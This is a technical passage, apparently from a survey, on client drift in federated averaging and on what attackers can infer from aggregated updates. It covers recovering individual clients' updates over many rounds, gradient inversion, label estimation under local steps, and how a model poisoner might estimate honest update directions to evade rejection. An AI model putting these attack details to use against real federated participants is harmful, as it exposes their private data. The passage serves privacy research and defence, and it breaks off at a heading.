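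The two terms are equal when $n$ is $(1-1/K)$ times the ratio of $C_{\text{within}}$ to $C_{\text{between}}$. For four clients whose $C_{\text{between}}$ is a twentieth of $C_{\text{within}}$, they are equal at 15 examples per client. With more examples, most of the expected gap comes from real differences between the clients.

Some differences between clients' data, however, leave the floor at zero. In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs. If two hospitals have the same mix of patients but record outcomes differently, their gradients differ but their Hessians are equal, so the floor is zero. If the patients differ but the same true model $w^*$ links inputs to outcomes at every hospital, then $\bar g_k=\bar H_k(w-w^*)$, and the floor is the variance of the Hessians multiplied by $w-w^*$. This floor reaches zero only when training reaches $w^*$. In a neural network, the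 Hessian usually depends on both inputs and labels, so either kind of difference can produce a nonzero floor.

### A worst-case bound and its slack

Computing the covariance requires the clients' data, so convergence theory uses upper bounds instead. Wang, Tuor and colleagues proved an early bound on the gap between the clients' average model and a model that starts from the same point and follows gradient descent on the pooled data. This second model is the super-client, though they use a different name for it.

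Their bound uses two constants. The gradient divergence $\delta$ is the weighted average of limits $\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the furthest that client $k$'s gradient can be from the pooled gradient at the same $w$. The smoothness $\beta$ limits curvature: moving the model by a distance $r$ changes any client's gradient by at most $\beta r$. For convex losses, the gap after $\tau$ steps is at most

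$$h(\tau)=\frac{\delta}{\beta}\bigl((1+\eta\beta)^\tau-1\bigr)-\eta\delta\tau .$$

The proof first bounds the distance between one client and the super-client. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most $1+\eta\beta$ and adds at most $\eta\delta_k$. The proof then averages over clients, which cancels the direct effect of their different gradients and accounts for the subtracted $\eta\delta\tau$. Only the effect of computing gradients at different points remains.

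Setting $\tau=1$ gives $h(1)=0$, as it should. At $\tau=2$ the bound is $\eta^2\beta\delta$. In general it begins with $\eta^2\beta\delta\,\tau(\tau-1)/2$, the same count of pairs of steps as in the exact expansion, with $\beta\delta$ in place of the covariance. For large $\tau$ the power $(1+\eta\beta)^\tau$ dominates and the bound grows exponentially. In the toy case $\beta=3$, and $\delta=2$ is enough along the super-client's path:

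| Local steps $\tau$ | Actual gap | Bound $h(\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.434 | 122 |

Some of this slack is easy to remove when the loss is convex, because a gradient step with $\eta\le 2/\beta$ then never pushes two models further apart, and the factor $1+\eta\beta$ can be replaced by 1. The same argument then gives $\eta^2\beta\delta\,\tau(\tau-1)/2$, which is 11.4 at twenty steps instead of 122. Neural network losses are not convex, and nearby models separate exponentially in directions of negative curvature, so the original form is harder to dismiss for them.

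The rest of the slack arises because $h$ doesn't depend on whether the clients' curvatures differ. If both toy clients have curvature 2, the actual gap is zero at every $\tau$, but $h(5)$ is 0.49.

Wang, Wang and colleagues use a constant, $L_h$, to bound how far the clients' average gradient can stray from the pooled gradient. This constant depends on how the clients' data differ. For quadratic losses, it is the largest deviation of a client's Hessian from the pooled Hessian. After one full-batch step, the super-client is exactly at the average model, so the gap between them after two steps is at most $\eta^2L_h\zeta$, where $\zeta$ bounds the distance between any client's gradient and the pooled one. In the toy case, $L_h$ is 1 and the bound is 0.02, which equals the actual gap.

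The two constants differ greatly in neural networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues estimated both for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As the share of each client's images drawn from a single class rose from 25% to 100%, the estimated smoothness of the clients' losses rose from 448 to 1,662, while $L_h$ rose only from 0.96 to 2.15. At 100%, replacing the smoothness with $L_h$ makes the two-step bound about 770 times smaller. The estimates are based on only some of the possible models, so the true worst case may be higher, but probably not by enough to close that gap.

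### Experiments with sorted data

Karimireddy and colleagues credit *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) with the first experimental observation of client drift. Zhao and colleagues split each of three datasets among ten clients and controlled how unevenly the classes were spread. For each client, they added up the absolute differences between each class's share of the client's data and its share of the whole dataset. They call this sum the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, it ranges from 0, when every client has the same mix, to 1.8, when every client has a single class.

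They then compared one round of FedAvg with ordinary SGD on the pooled data, which is close to what a super-client would do. SGD started from the same weights and used batches ten times as large. The difference between the two resulting models, relative to the norm of the SGD model's weights, rose with the distance in every layer, and most in the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected one. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) reports a partly similar pattern in a deeper network, where the clients' models differed most in the deeper layers, especially the final classifier. An attacker who relies on the super-client approximation is therefore likely to find it less accurate in some layers than in others.

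Test accuracy after 500 rounds also fell as the distance grew, but unevenly. On CIFAR-10 it was 81.0% at a distance of 0 and still 78.2% at 1.08, then dropped to 69.1% at 1.62 and 44.0% at 1.8. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by only six points over the whole range.

These figures have limited use for judging a single round. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound with two parts: the divergence inherited from earlier rounds, which each new round can amplify, and the divergence that the new round adds. Only the second part applies to an attacker, whose super-client starts each round from the current global model. The earth mover's distance also compares only class labels. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners would have a distance of 0, even though their gradients and Hessians could differ.

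### How SCAFFOLD corrects drift

Karimireddy and colleagues measure differences between clients in two separate ways. Gradient dissimilarity, $G$, comes from the condition

$$\frac1K\sum_k\lVert\nabla F_k(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+b^2\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $b$ is a second constant, so at the pooled optimum $G$ limits how strongly the clients still pull in different directions. Hessian dissimilarity, $d$, is the furthest any client's Hessian can be from the pooled one. Either can be large while the other is zero. Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, likewise point out that a gradient measure of zero does not make the clients identical.

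SCAFFOLD gives a lower bound on FedAvg's error when clients drift. For any $G$ there are convex losses, with curvature of at least $\mu$, on which FedAvg's loss after $R$ rounds still exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $G^2/(\mu R^2)$. This holds even with full-batch gradients and every client participating, as long as each client takes at least two steps. Gradient descent on the pooled data would reduce the error exponentially with $R$. FedAvg converges more slowly because it has to take smaller steps to limit the drift.

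Drift depends on more than $G$, although Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that $G$ determines the amount exactly. Quadratic clients with equal Hessians have no super-client divergence at any $G$. In the paper's two-client simulations, which are based on the lower bound, a larger $G$ slows FedAvg because the curvatures differ too, with a Hessian dissimilarity as large as the smoothness constant.

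Their remedy is to give each client a correction, called a control variate. Client $k$ keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates. Each local step becomes

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-\eta\bigl(\nabla F_k(w_k)-c_k+c\bigr).$$

If the estimates are exact at the start of the round, so that $c_k=g_k$ and $c=g$, every client's first step is the pooled gradient step. On later steps, client $k$'s corrected gradient is about $g+H_k(w_k-w^t)$, which still depends on its own curvature $H_k$. Because all clients start with the same gradient, the covariance between gradients and curvatures is zero, and the $\eta^2$ term of the super-client divergence disappears.

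In the toy case, exact control variates cut the gap from 0.051 to 0.001 at three steps and from 0.286 to 0.041 at ten. At ten steps, the aggregate overshoots the super-client's update instead of falling short. In practice, the control variates are estimated from an earlier round, so the correction is less accurate. Drift correction brings the aggregate closer to what an attacker using the super-client approximation assumes.

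The remaining error depends on $d$. For quadratic losses, Karimireddy and colleagues find that additional local steps help only up to about $\beta/d$. They also tested the method by training logistic regression on handwritten characters, with 100 clients and 20 of them sampled in each round. The table gives the rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. One epoch is five local steps.

| Local epochs | FedAvg, data sorted by class | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% of data shuffled | SCAFFOLD, 10% shuffled |
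|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

On fully sorted data, more local training makes FedAvg slower, but shuffling just a tenth of the data reverses this effect. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage occurs when each client has only one class or very few.

SCAFFOLD requires every client to store a correction vector as large as the model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data*, argue that this is impractical for models with billions of parameters. In each round, their method projects the model, the gradients and the corrections onto a random low-dimensional subspace and trains only there. It carries over the components outside the subspace unchanged, so corrections from earlier rounds aren't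 lost when the subspace changes.

### Gradients or curvatures?

Theorists have since moved towards using Hessian dissimilarity, or how much the curvature of the loss differs between clients, to determine whether local steps help. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves that bounding how much clients' gradients differ at the optimum is not enough to show any advantage over mini-batch SGD, in which clients compute all their gradients at the shared model. FedAvg can outperform mini-batch SGD if Hessian dissimilarity is also small.

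Many earlier analyses instead assumed that the clients' gradients stay within a fixed distance of the pooled gradient at every $w$, as the definition of $\delta$ requires. Patel and colleagues note how restrictive this assumption is. For quadratic losses, the difference between a client's gradient and the pooled one changes linearly with $w$, so it is unbounded unless the Hessians are equal. In the toy case the size of the difference is $|w+2|$, so $\delta=2$ was valid only along the super-client's path.

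Patel and colleagues replace the fixed limit with one that depends on $w$. The clients' gradients at $w$ differ by roughly no more than their difference at the optimum plus $d$ times the distance from $w$ to the optimum. If the learning rate is small enough, training stays in a region where this limit is finite. For general convex losses with little gradient noise, they prove that FedAvg beats mini-batch SGD if $d$ is below about $\beta/\sqrt R$ and the gradient differences at the optimum are similarly small. Their lower bounds nearly match their upper bounds.

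One of their constructions also shows how drift can arise even when the clients' curvatures agree. It starts with a loss that has curvature 1 to the left of zero and 2 to the right, then subtracts $w$ for client A and adds $w$ for client B. The two Hessians are equal wherever they exist, and the pooled optimum is at zero. With $\eta=0.1$, the first step from zero takes A to 0.1 and B to −0.1. A is now in the steeper region and B in the flatter one, so the second step takes them to 0.18 and −0.19. Their average is now −0.005, whereas a super-client would have stayed at zero.

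This gap is of order $\eta^2$ and arises because the clients end up on different sides of a kink in the loss. Networks with the usual piecewise-linear activation functions have many kinks. Patel and colleagues say the gap would vanish if the loss were twice differentiable, but expanding in $\eta$ gives a gap that is generally of order $\eta^3$.

### The last rounds of training

The gap matters more as training progresses. Far from the optimum, the clients' gradients mostly point in similar directions, and drift is small compared with the update they share. Near the optimum, the pooled gradient approaches zero, but the clients' individual gradients do not.

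In the toy case with two local steps, the gap is 11% of the super-client's update when the round starts at $w=0$, 44% when it starts at −0.4, and 100% when it starts at −0.457. FedAvg stops moving at −0.457 because A's and B's updates cancel, while a super-client would continue to −0.5.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, worked out this resting point in general. For strongly convex losses and full-batch gradients it differs from the pooled optimum $w^*$ by

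$$\frac{\eta(\tau-1)}{2}\,H^{-1}\,\frac1K\sum_k(H_k-H)\,g_k ,$$

to first order in $\eta\tau$, with all gradients and Hessians taken at $w^*$. The pooled gradient is zero there, so the sum is once more the covariance between curvatures and gradients. The formula also follows from the second-order expansion, as the point where the pull of the pooled gradient balances the drift. For the toy clients it gives −0.463, close to the exact −0.457.

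In late rounds, an attacker who sees a small aggregate update from non-IID clients can't conclude that the pooled gradient is small. The update's direction is also an unreliable guide to the gradient's direction, because most of the update may be drift.

### Is real drift milder than the theory suggests?

The evidence so far comes mostly from worst cases and from data that researchers sorted on purpose. Wang, Das and colleagues instead used naturally divided data, with handwriting grouped by writer and Stack Overflow posts grouped by user. They trained a model close to the pooled optimum, let each client take local steps from there and averaged the results. The average barely moved, although the typical client's deviation grew slowly with the number of steps. They add that SCAFFOLD and FedAvg perform about equally well on many realistic datasets.

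At two points during training on the handwriting data, the usual bound based on individual deviations was about ten times too large. But this second measurement is less informative about an attacker's error, because it compares the aggregate with the gradient at the start of the round, and a super-client's update also departs from that gradient as the super-client trains.

Wang, Wang and colleagues report a similar contrast between theory and practice. They trained networks on partly sorted images with up to 80 local steps per round. For a given number of rounds, the largest number of steps gave the lowest training loss, even when three quarters of each client's data came from one class. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025) states that more local steps can speed up training where older theory predicts harm, but its comparisons show that performance falls as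 the clients become more different.

Pretrained models may reduce the problem further. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that clients' updates agree more when training starts from pretrained weights than from random ones. In its own experiments, which trained only small modules added to text classifiers, there was no sign that the majority's updates overwrote the smallest client's. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), eight clients fine-tuned a robot-control model, each on different tasks. FedProx, which penalises clients for moving away from the shared model, did 3.25% worse than plain FedAvg because the clients' optima were far apart and the penalty held back useful progress.

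Good training results are still only weak evidence that the aggregate matches a super-client's update. The cancellation also depends on the number of clients, $K$. In the regression model of Wang, Das and colleagues, the average drift at the optimum is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nK}$, so with the same $n$, four hospitals have half the drift of one, and 10,000 phones have a hundredth. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (November 2026) notes that researchers have not settled how much heterogeneity harms FedAvg.

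### Random batches and absent clients

Clients usually compute each gradient on a random batch, which adds noise to their updates. Wang, Das and colleagues show that if clients draw every batch independently, the noise in a round's average gradient has variance at most about $2\sigma^2/(K\tau)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one batch gradient. Relative to the update, noise therefore falls as clients or steps increase, whereas drift grows with the number of steps. Clients that make complete passes over their data add even less noise, because each example then counts equally in the leading term and the order of the batches affects only terms in $\eta^2$ and higher.

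Gradient noise also shifts the point where training settles, even if all clients have identical data. Mangold and colleagues find that this shift is proportional to $\eta/K$ and to the third derivative of the loss, so it vanishes for quadratics. To this order, FedAvg has the same shift as a super-client that pools the clients' batches, because pooling divides the variance of the gradient noise by $K$. SCAFFOLD does not remove the shift, and *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) calculates an additional one that SCAFFOLD's stored corrections cause.

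Client sampling changes whose data the aggregate represents. With one full-batch step, the aggregate still equals the update of a super-client that holds the participants' data, but it can be far from the update of a super-client that holds all clients' data. Wang, Wang and colleagues find that the resulting error in training falls as more clients take part, and that a small $L_h$ does not reduce it. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments on fully sorted data, FedAvg needed 179 rounds to reach 45% accuracy with 20% of the clients in each round, and more than 1,000 rounds with 1%.

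If some clients are available more often than others, the error does not average out over time. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives an example with two clients that have equal curvature and optima at 0 and 100. If the first client is available in 90% of rounds and the second in 10%, independently, and the server averages the updates from available clients, the model settles at about 6 on average, whereas the pooled optimum is 50. Yet because the curvatures are equal, the aggregate in every round exactly matches the update of a super-client holding the data of the clients available in that round.

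## Does the aggregate resemble any single client's update?

At a low learning rate the aggregate update nearly equals the super-client's, because the differences between the clients' gradients cancel in the average. For one real client $j$ nothing cancels. Subtracting the aggregate from its individual update leaves

$$\Delta_j-\Delta=-\eta\tau\,(g_j-g)+O(\eta^2).$$

This mismatch is of first order in $\eta$, like the updates themselves, so a lower learning rate doesn't make it smaller relative to them. In the toy case with two local steps, cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the super-client divergence from 11% to 1% of the super-client's update. But client B's update is 3.2 times the aggregate at the higher rate and still 3.0 times at the lower one, and client A's update points in the opposite direction to the aggregate at both rates.

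### The geometry of an average

In a model with millions of parameters, two updates can also be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. Suppose $K$ clients with equal amounts of data send updates of equal length $\ell$, and every pair is orthogonal. All products between different clients are then zero, so

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2=\frac{\ell^2}{K},\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_j=\frac{\ell^2}{K}.$$

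The average has length $\ell/\sqrt K$. Its cosine similarity with each client's update (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.71 for two clients, 0.35 for eight and 0.1 for 100.

The distance from the average to any one update is $\ell\sqrt{1-1/K}$. With 100 clients this is 99.5% of $\ell$, so an attacker who treats the aggregate $\Delta$ as client $j$'s update $\Delta_j$ makes almost as large an error as one who assumes that client $j$'s update is zero. Rescaling $\Delta$ cannot bring it closer to $\Delta_j$.

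Clients usually share some direction, though. If every pair of updates has cosine $\rho$, the average's cosine with each update becomes

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}} .$$

| Clients $K$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

As clients join, the cosine falls towards $\sqrt\rho$ instead of zero, so even a weak common direction matters in large rounds. But in those rounds, the aggregate resembles client $j$'s update mostly in the component that client $j$ shares with the other clients.

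The same expression gives the length of the average as a fraction of $\ell$. A participant whose own update has a typical length can use this to estimate how closely the other clients' updates agree without seeing them. For example, if there are eight clients and the aggregate is 0.46 times as long as the participant's update, the typical pairwise cosine is about 0.1.

The aggregate resembles one client's update more closely when that client dominates. If eight clients have orthogonal updates of equal length, and one holds half the data while the others share the rest equally, the aggregate's cosine is 0.94 with the large client's update and 0.13 with each of the others. A longer update has a similar effect. If all eight clients hold equal data but one update is three times as long as each of the others, the cosines are 0.75 with the longer update and 0.25 with the rest. The two effects often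 coincide, since clients that train for a fixed number of epochs take more steps if they have more data. An attacker who treated the aggregate as one hospital's update might be nearly right if that hospital were the largest, but badly wrong otherwise.

The aggregate can still reveal information about a client when the cosine is low. Updates that change different parameters are also orthogonal, but their average contains each of them intact, only scaled down. This happens with a word that only one keyboard user has typed. If the updates change the same parameters, their contributions mix and the average no longer determines the individual updates.

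### How closely federated clients agree

Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured both the angles between clients' updates and the length of the average update. Their largest task was predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts, which were divided by author among 342,477 training clients. In each round, a random group of clients trained for one epoch on their own posts. With 50 clients per round, the mean cosine between updates, taken over all 1,225 pairs, was close to zero within a few rounds.

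The length of the aggregate gave a second, demanding test of orthogonality. It fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, and scaling the length from rounds of 50 clients by this rule predicted the lengths for other round sizes very well. If the updates shared a common direction, the length would stop falling as $K$ grows. At 800 clients, even a mean cosine of 0.01 would make the average about 2.5 times as long as the rule predicts from rounds of 50. Charles and colleagues also shortened unusually long updates before averaging, which brings the updates closer to the equal lengths assumed above without changing the cosines.

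The pattern held for handwritten characters, small photographs and lines from Shakespeare's plays. If 50 client updates are orthogonal to one another and equal in length, their aggregate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with each of them.

FedSGD's pairwise cosines were clearly higher than FedAvg's, especially in the middle of training, and its aggregate became only slightly shorter as more clients joined. This appears to contradict the expansion in $\eta$, whose leading term for FedAvg, $-\eta\tau g_k$, points in the same direction as a FedSGD update from the same model.

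One explanation is client drift during the later local steps. Another is that the two algorithms were training different models. FedAvg makes more progress per round, and even the clients' single gradients agree less near the pooled optimum. On the handwriting task, the FedSGD cosines approached those of FedAvg by round 1,500, as expected under the second explanation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement local steps cause by themselves.

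When a server averages such updates, the aggregate shrinks as more clients join a round, so the model makes less progress than the number of clients would suggest. To counter this, Charles and colleagues tried dividing the aggregate by its length and taking a step of fixed size, which often improved training accuracy in large rounds. With this change, the difference between consecutive global models shows the aggregate's direction but not its length, so a participant can no longer use the length to estimate how well the clients agree.

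### Language models trained with many local steps

Workers in DiLoCo, the variant of FedAvg for pretraining language models, usually draw their text from the same source. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, found that the cosine similarity between workers' updates began at about 0.1, stayed near zero for most of training and ended at about −0.1. It was lower for larger models. This suggests that different data is not the only cause of disagreement, since workers' updates should otherwise be much more alike than those of phone owners.

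The main experiments used two workers, which synchronised every 30 or 100 steps. For two updates of equal length, a pairwise cosine of −0.1 means each has a cosine of 0.67 with their average. The first transformer layer had a significantly higher pairwise cosine than the others at every model size, so an average can resemble a worker's update more closely in some layers than in others.

With a billion parameters and 30 local steps, DiLoCo nevertheless reached the same validation loss as fully synchronised training, 2.49. In another comparison, the average of the workers' models had a loss of 2.68, while a single worker's model had 2.77. Much of the difference between workers' updates is apparently noise that averaging removes. Applying the average therefore has roughly the same effect as pooled training, although the workers' updates have almost nothing in common.

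*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) splits each worker's update into its expected value $\mu$ and a random part with covariance $C$, the matrix that describes how far the random part spreads in each direction. If the workers' random parts are uncorrelated and have the same covariance, the average of $K$ workers' updates has the same $\mu$ but covariance $C/K$. For IID workers, the pairwise cosine $\rho$ is roughly the share of an update's squared length that comes from $\mu$, so a cosine near zero means that the random part makes up nearly all of each update.

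The number of workers affects this share if the total batch is fixed, because adding workers gives each one a smaller batch, which makes its update noisier and lowers $\rho$. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, which divides a fixed total batch this way, the validation loss of a model with 178 million parameters rose from 2.87 with one worker to 3.36 with 128. Increasing the number of local steps from 30 to 240, with eight workers, raised it only from 2.95 to 3.01. These are losses, not angles, but they are consistent with the average getting worse as the individual updates get noisier. Federated clients who bring their own data don't face this effect, since adding a client doesn't shrink the others' batches.

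Client updates can also be closely aligned rather than nearly orthogonal. *MT-DAO* (2025) adds a slowly changing momentum, a running average of past gradients that contributes to every step. The cosine between a worker's update and the aggregate exceeded 0.95, higher than with the standard methods it was compared with. For updates of equal length, this implies a pairwise cosine of at least 0.8, whatever the number of workers.

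An attacker would gain less from the aggregate than one might expect from its high cosine similarity to a worker's update. The updates were just as closely aligned with the global momentum, which summarises earlier rounds, so most of what the aggregate shares with a worker's update was predictable before the worker saw its current data. The aggregate is a good substitute for the update as a vector, but the information about the worker's latest examples may lie in the small difference between the two.

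### Recovering individual updates from many rounds

An attacker who needs one client's update doesn't have to extract it from a single average. If different clients take part in different rounds, the aggregates form a system of equations. So, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, illustrate this with three clients and three rounds, in which each pair of clients takes part once. Write $s_{12}$ for the sum of clients 1 and 2's updates, and so on. If nobody's update changes between rounds, then

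$$\Delta_1=\tfrac12\,(s_{12}+s_{13}-s_{23}),$$

and the other two follow in the same way. With updates of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, the sums are $s_{12}=0.3$, $s_{13}=0.7$ and $s_{23}=0.2$, and the formula returns 0.4 for client 1. Secure aggregation has worked correctly in every round, yet the server ends up with every individual update.

In general, suppose $M$ clients take part over $R$ rounds, and let $P$ be the $R \times M$ matrix whose entries are 1 if the client took part in that round and 0 otherwise. The observed sums are $P$ times the list of individual updates. The server can solve for every individual update if $P$ has rank $M$, which requires at least $M$ rounds with sufficiently different sets of participants. The sums in a real protocol contain $n_k\Delta_k$, so the server must also know $n_k$ to get the update's length, but not its direction.

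If every hospital takes part in every round, all rows of $P$ are the same, and observing more rounds doesn't help an attacker isolate one hospital's update. But if one hospital misses a round, the attacker can subtract that round's sum from the sum of a round the hospital joined. The result is that hospital's weighted update, as long as the other hospitals' updates are the same in both rounds.

Random client selection, the usual practice with phones, exposes every client's update fairly quickly. For a server that picks a fixed fraction of $M$ clients at random each round, So and colleagues prove that the probability of it being able to recover all their updates after $M$ rounds approaches 1 exponentially as $M$ grows. In their simulation with 120 clients and 12 selected per round, the protection failed after roughly 120 rounds.

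All this assumes that a client's update stays the same between rounds, but it normally changes because the global model has moved. If client 2's update in the small example drops from −0.1 to −0.2 before the round with client 3, then $s_{23}$ becomes 0.1 and the server's estimate for client 1 becomes 0.45 instead of 0.4, an error half the size of client 2's change.

When the global model moves by $\delta$, client $k$'s next update changes, to first order, by $-\eta\tau H_k\delta$. In the toy case with two local steps, the first round moves the model from 0 to −0.16. A's update then grows by 16%, from 0.19 to 0.22, and B's shrinks by 16%. These changes get smaller as training converges, until FedAvg reaches its fixed point and A and B send the same two opposite updates every round. Combining rounds works best for an attacker in these late rounds, when relying on the super-client approximation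 works worst.

A longer version of *Securing Secure Aggregation* tests recovery under such favourable conditions. Forty clients with non-IID photographs trained a small network, with eight clients per round each training for one local epoch. The server used least squares to estimate the individual updates from the sums for rounds 1,460 to 1,500. The squared error averaged 0.67% of an update's squared length, which corresponds to an error about 8% as long as the update. Estimating the updates from a single round's sum of eight orthogonal updates would give a squared error of 87.5%.

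The paper's countermeasure makes fixed groups of clients take part together or not at all, so the server can recover only a group's sum. With pairs, the average squared error rose to 78%. Two orthogonal updates of equal length would give 50%, so the paired updates probably differed in length or partly opposed each other.

### What local steps do to the recovery

Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, studied a server that doesn't know which clients took part in which round. It has only summary statistics of the kind operators collect to monitor devices, such as how often a client trained in each block of ten rounds. The server looks for lists of ones and zeros, marking the rounds each client joined, that agree with these counts and could have produced the observed sums. Once it has reconstructed the participation matrix $P$ from these lists, it solves for the individual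 updates.

Their server also keeps sending out the same global model instead of applying the updates. This removes the main reason for a client's update to change, but the server is then no longer honest-but-curious. A client that compares consecutive global models, as in FedQS, would notice that the model had not changed.

Even when it starts from the same model, a client that trains on random batches gets a slightly different result each time. Lam and colleagues treat these differences as noise and aim to recover each client's average update over the rounds. They tested this with 100 clients over 200 rounds. About ten clients took part in each round, and they trained locally for 1 to 64 epochs, depending on the setting. In most settings, the server reconstructed all of $P$.

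The failures are informative. In the hardest case, each client held 64 images, used batches of eight and trained on a random 90% of its data. These are the shares of $P$ that the server reconstructed:

| Local epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of $P$ reconstructed | 6% | 66% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 85% |

More local training helped the attacker at first. Lam and colleagues suggest that updates after one epoch are small and hard to tell apart, whereas after 64 epochs they vary too much between rounds. Client drift can therefore hinder an attacker who treats the aggregate as one client's update, because it moves the aggregate away from a super-client's update. It can also help an attacker who tries to separate the clients' contributions, because it makes them more distinctive. This benefit was measured with a fixed model. In ordinary training,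 a larger $\eta\tau$ also makes the updates change more from round to round.

A recovered update belongs to a particular client, so anything an attacker infers from it is about that client. Lam and colleagues also ran gradient inversion on recovered updates from clients that had trained for four epochs on 64 images each. The best reconstruction had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.6, compared with 13.3 from an aggregate of ten clients and 16.0 from a single client's update. The recovered update may have given a better result than the single update because it averages out the noise of many rounds. Each score is only for the image that came closest to a real one, on a small network, so the scores are little guide to how many of the 64 images an attacker could recover.

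### What a model poisoner can learn from the average

Individual updates also matter to a model poisoner, a participant who sends a false update to corrupt the model rather than to read data. If the server can see individual updates and rejects unusual ones, the poisoner needs to know the common direction of honest updates and their spread around it. The poisoner sees neither directly, but can estimate the direction from past changes in the global model.

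In Belilovsky and colleagues' terms, averaging keeps the common part $\mu$ and divides the random part's typical length by $\sqrt K$. Suppose 100 clients take part and the pairwise cosine between their updates is only 0.01. One client's update then has a cosine of about 0.1 with $\mu$. The aggregate has a cosine of about 0.71 with $\mu$, but only 0.14 with any one client's update. The aggregate therefore approximates the average direction of honest clients' updates fairly well, but it is a poor example of a single honest client's update.

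The spread of client updates is harder to estimate because averaging cancels the deviations that define it. Updates of 1 and −1 have the same average as updates of 100 and −100. Past aggregates vary around their own mean, but part of that variation comes from the model's movement and from changes in who took part. $R$ aggregates can also show variation in at most $R-1$ independent directions, out of millions. If the poisoner's data are typical, its own honest update gives some idea of how far clients typically stray from the average, but only one example of the directions in which they stray.

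Workers disagree more in some directions than in others. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) uses the gap between workers to estimate the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. In its experiments on small image and text models, weakening the part of the update along these directions made the training loss fall faster, as did strengthening the rest. The workers' disagreement thus provides information about the loss that their common progress does not.

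A copy of the average also wouldn't pass for an ordinary update. If honest updates are nearly orthogonal and 100 clients take part, the copy is only a tenth as long as an honest update, so a server that compares lengths would detect it.

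## How do reconstruction attacks cope with local steps they cannot see?

An attacker can have one client's update either because the server receives updates separately or because the attacker is one of two hospitals and has subtracted its own update from the aggregate. The attacker then has no averaging over clients to undo, but still sees only the model's weights before and after the client's local training.

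*Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and Zuazua, 2023; revised journal version 2026) lists what an honest-but-curious server knows about the training: the model, the loss function, the starting weights, the size of the client's dataset, the learning rate, and the numbers of epochs and batches. The server doesn't know how the client shuffled its data, which examples shared a batch, or the model's intermediate weights.

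### What the update leaves out

The weights matter because the update is a sum of gradients taken at different points. Suppose a loss has two parameters, with curvatures 1 and 3, and the model starts one unit from the optimum in both. At $\eta=0.1$, the first full-batch step moves the parameters by 0.1 and 0.3. After ten steps they have moved by 0.65 and 0.97, because the second parameter is almost at its optimum and has nearly stopped. The ratio of the movements has halved, and the cosine similarity between the whole update and the first step is 0.96. An attacker who looked for data whose gradient at $w^t$ points exactly along the update would therefore find the wrong data.

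The order of the batches changes the update too. Suppose a client holds two examples, whose losses are those of A and B in the toy case, and takes one step on each. With $\eta=0.1$, it ends at −0.23 if A comes first and at −0.17 if B does. The difference is about 30% of the update. With $\eta=0.01$ it is 3%, since order affects only the terms in $\eta^2$ and higher. A client can split 50 images into ten ordered batches of five in about $5\times10^{43}$ ways in each epoch, so an attacker can't try them all.

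Labels are the third unknown. Most attacks estimate them before the images, which makes the images easier to reconstruct. In a classifier's last layer, the gradient of a class's bias is the average probability that the model gives the class, minus the class's true share of the examples. With one gradient, the attacker can estimate the probability by feeding random inputs to the model, then subtract the gradient to estimate the share. But the probability changes during local training.

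For example, suppose 10 of a client's 50 examples belong to one class, and the model's average probability for that class rises steadily from 10% to 18%. The average gradient over the steps is −0.06. An attacker who assumes 10% throughout infers a share of 16%, or 8 examples. Dimitrov and colleagues interpolate between estimates made with the starting and final weights. Here, that gives an average probability of 14% and the correct count of 10. With small colour photographs and 100 local steps, their method got an average of 4.9 of 50 labels wrong, versus 12.2 using the starting weights alone.

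### When the attacker can repeat the client's training

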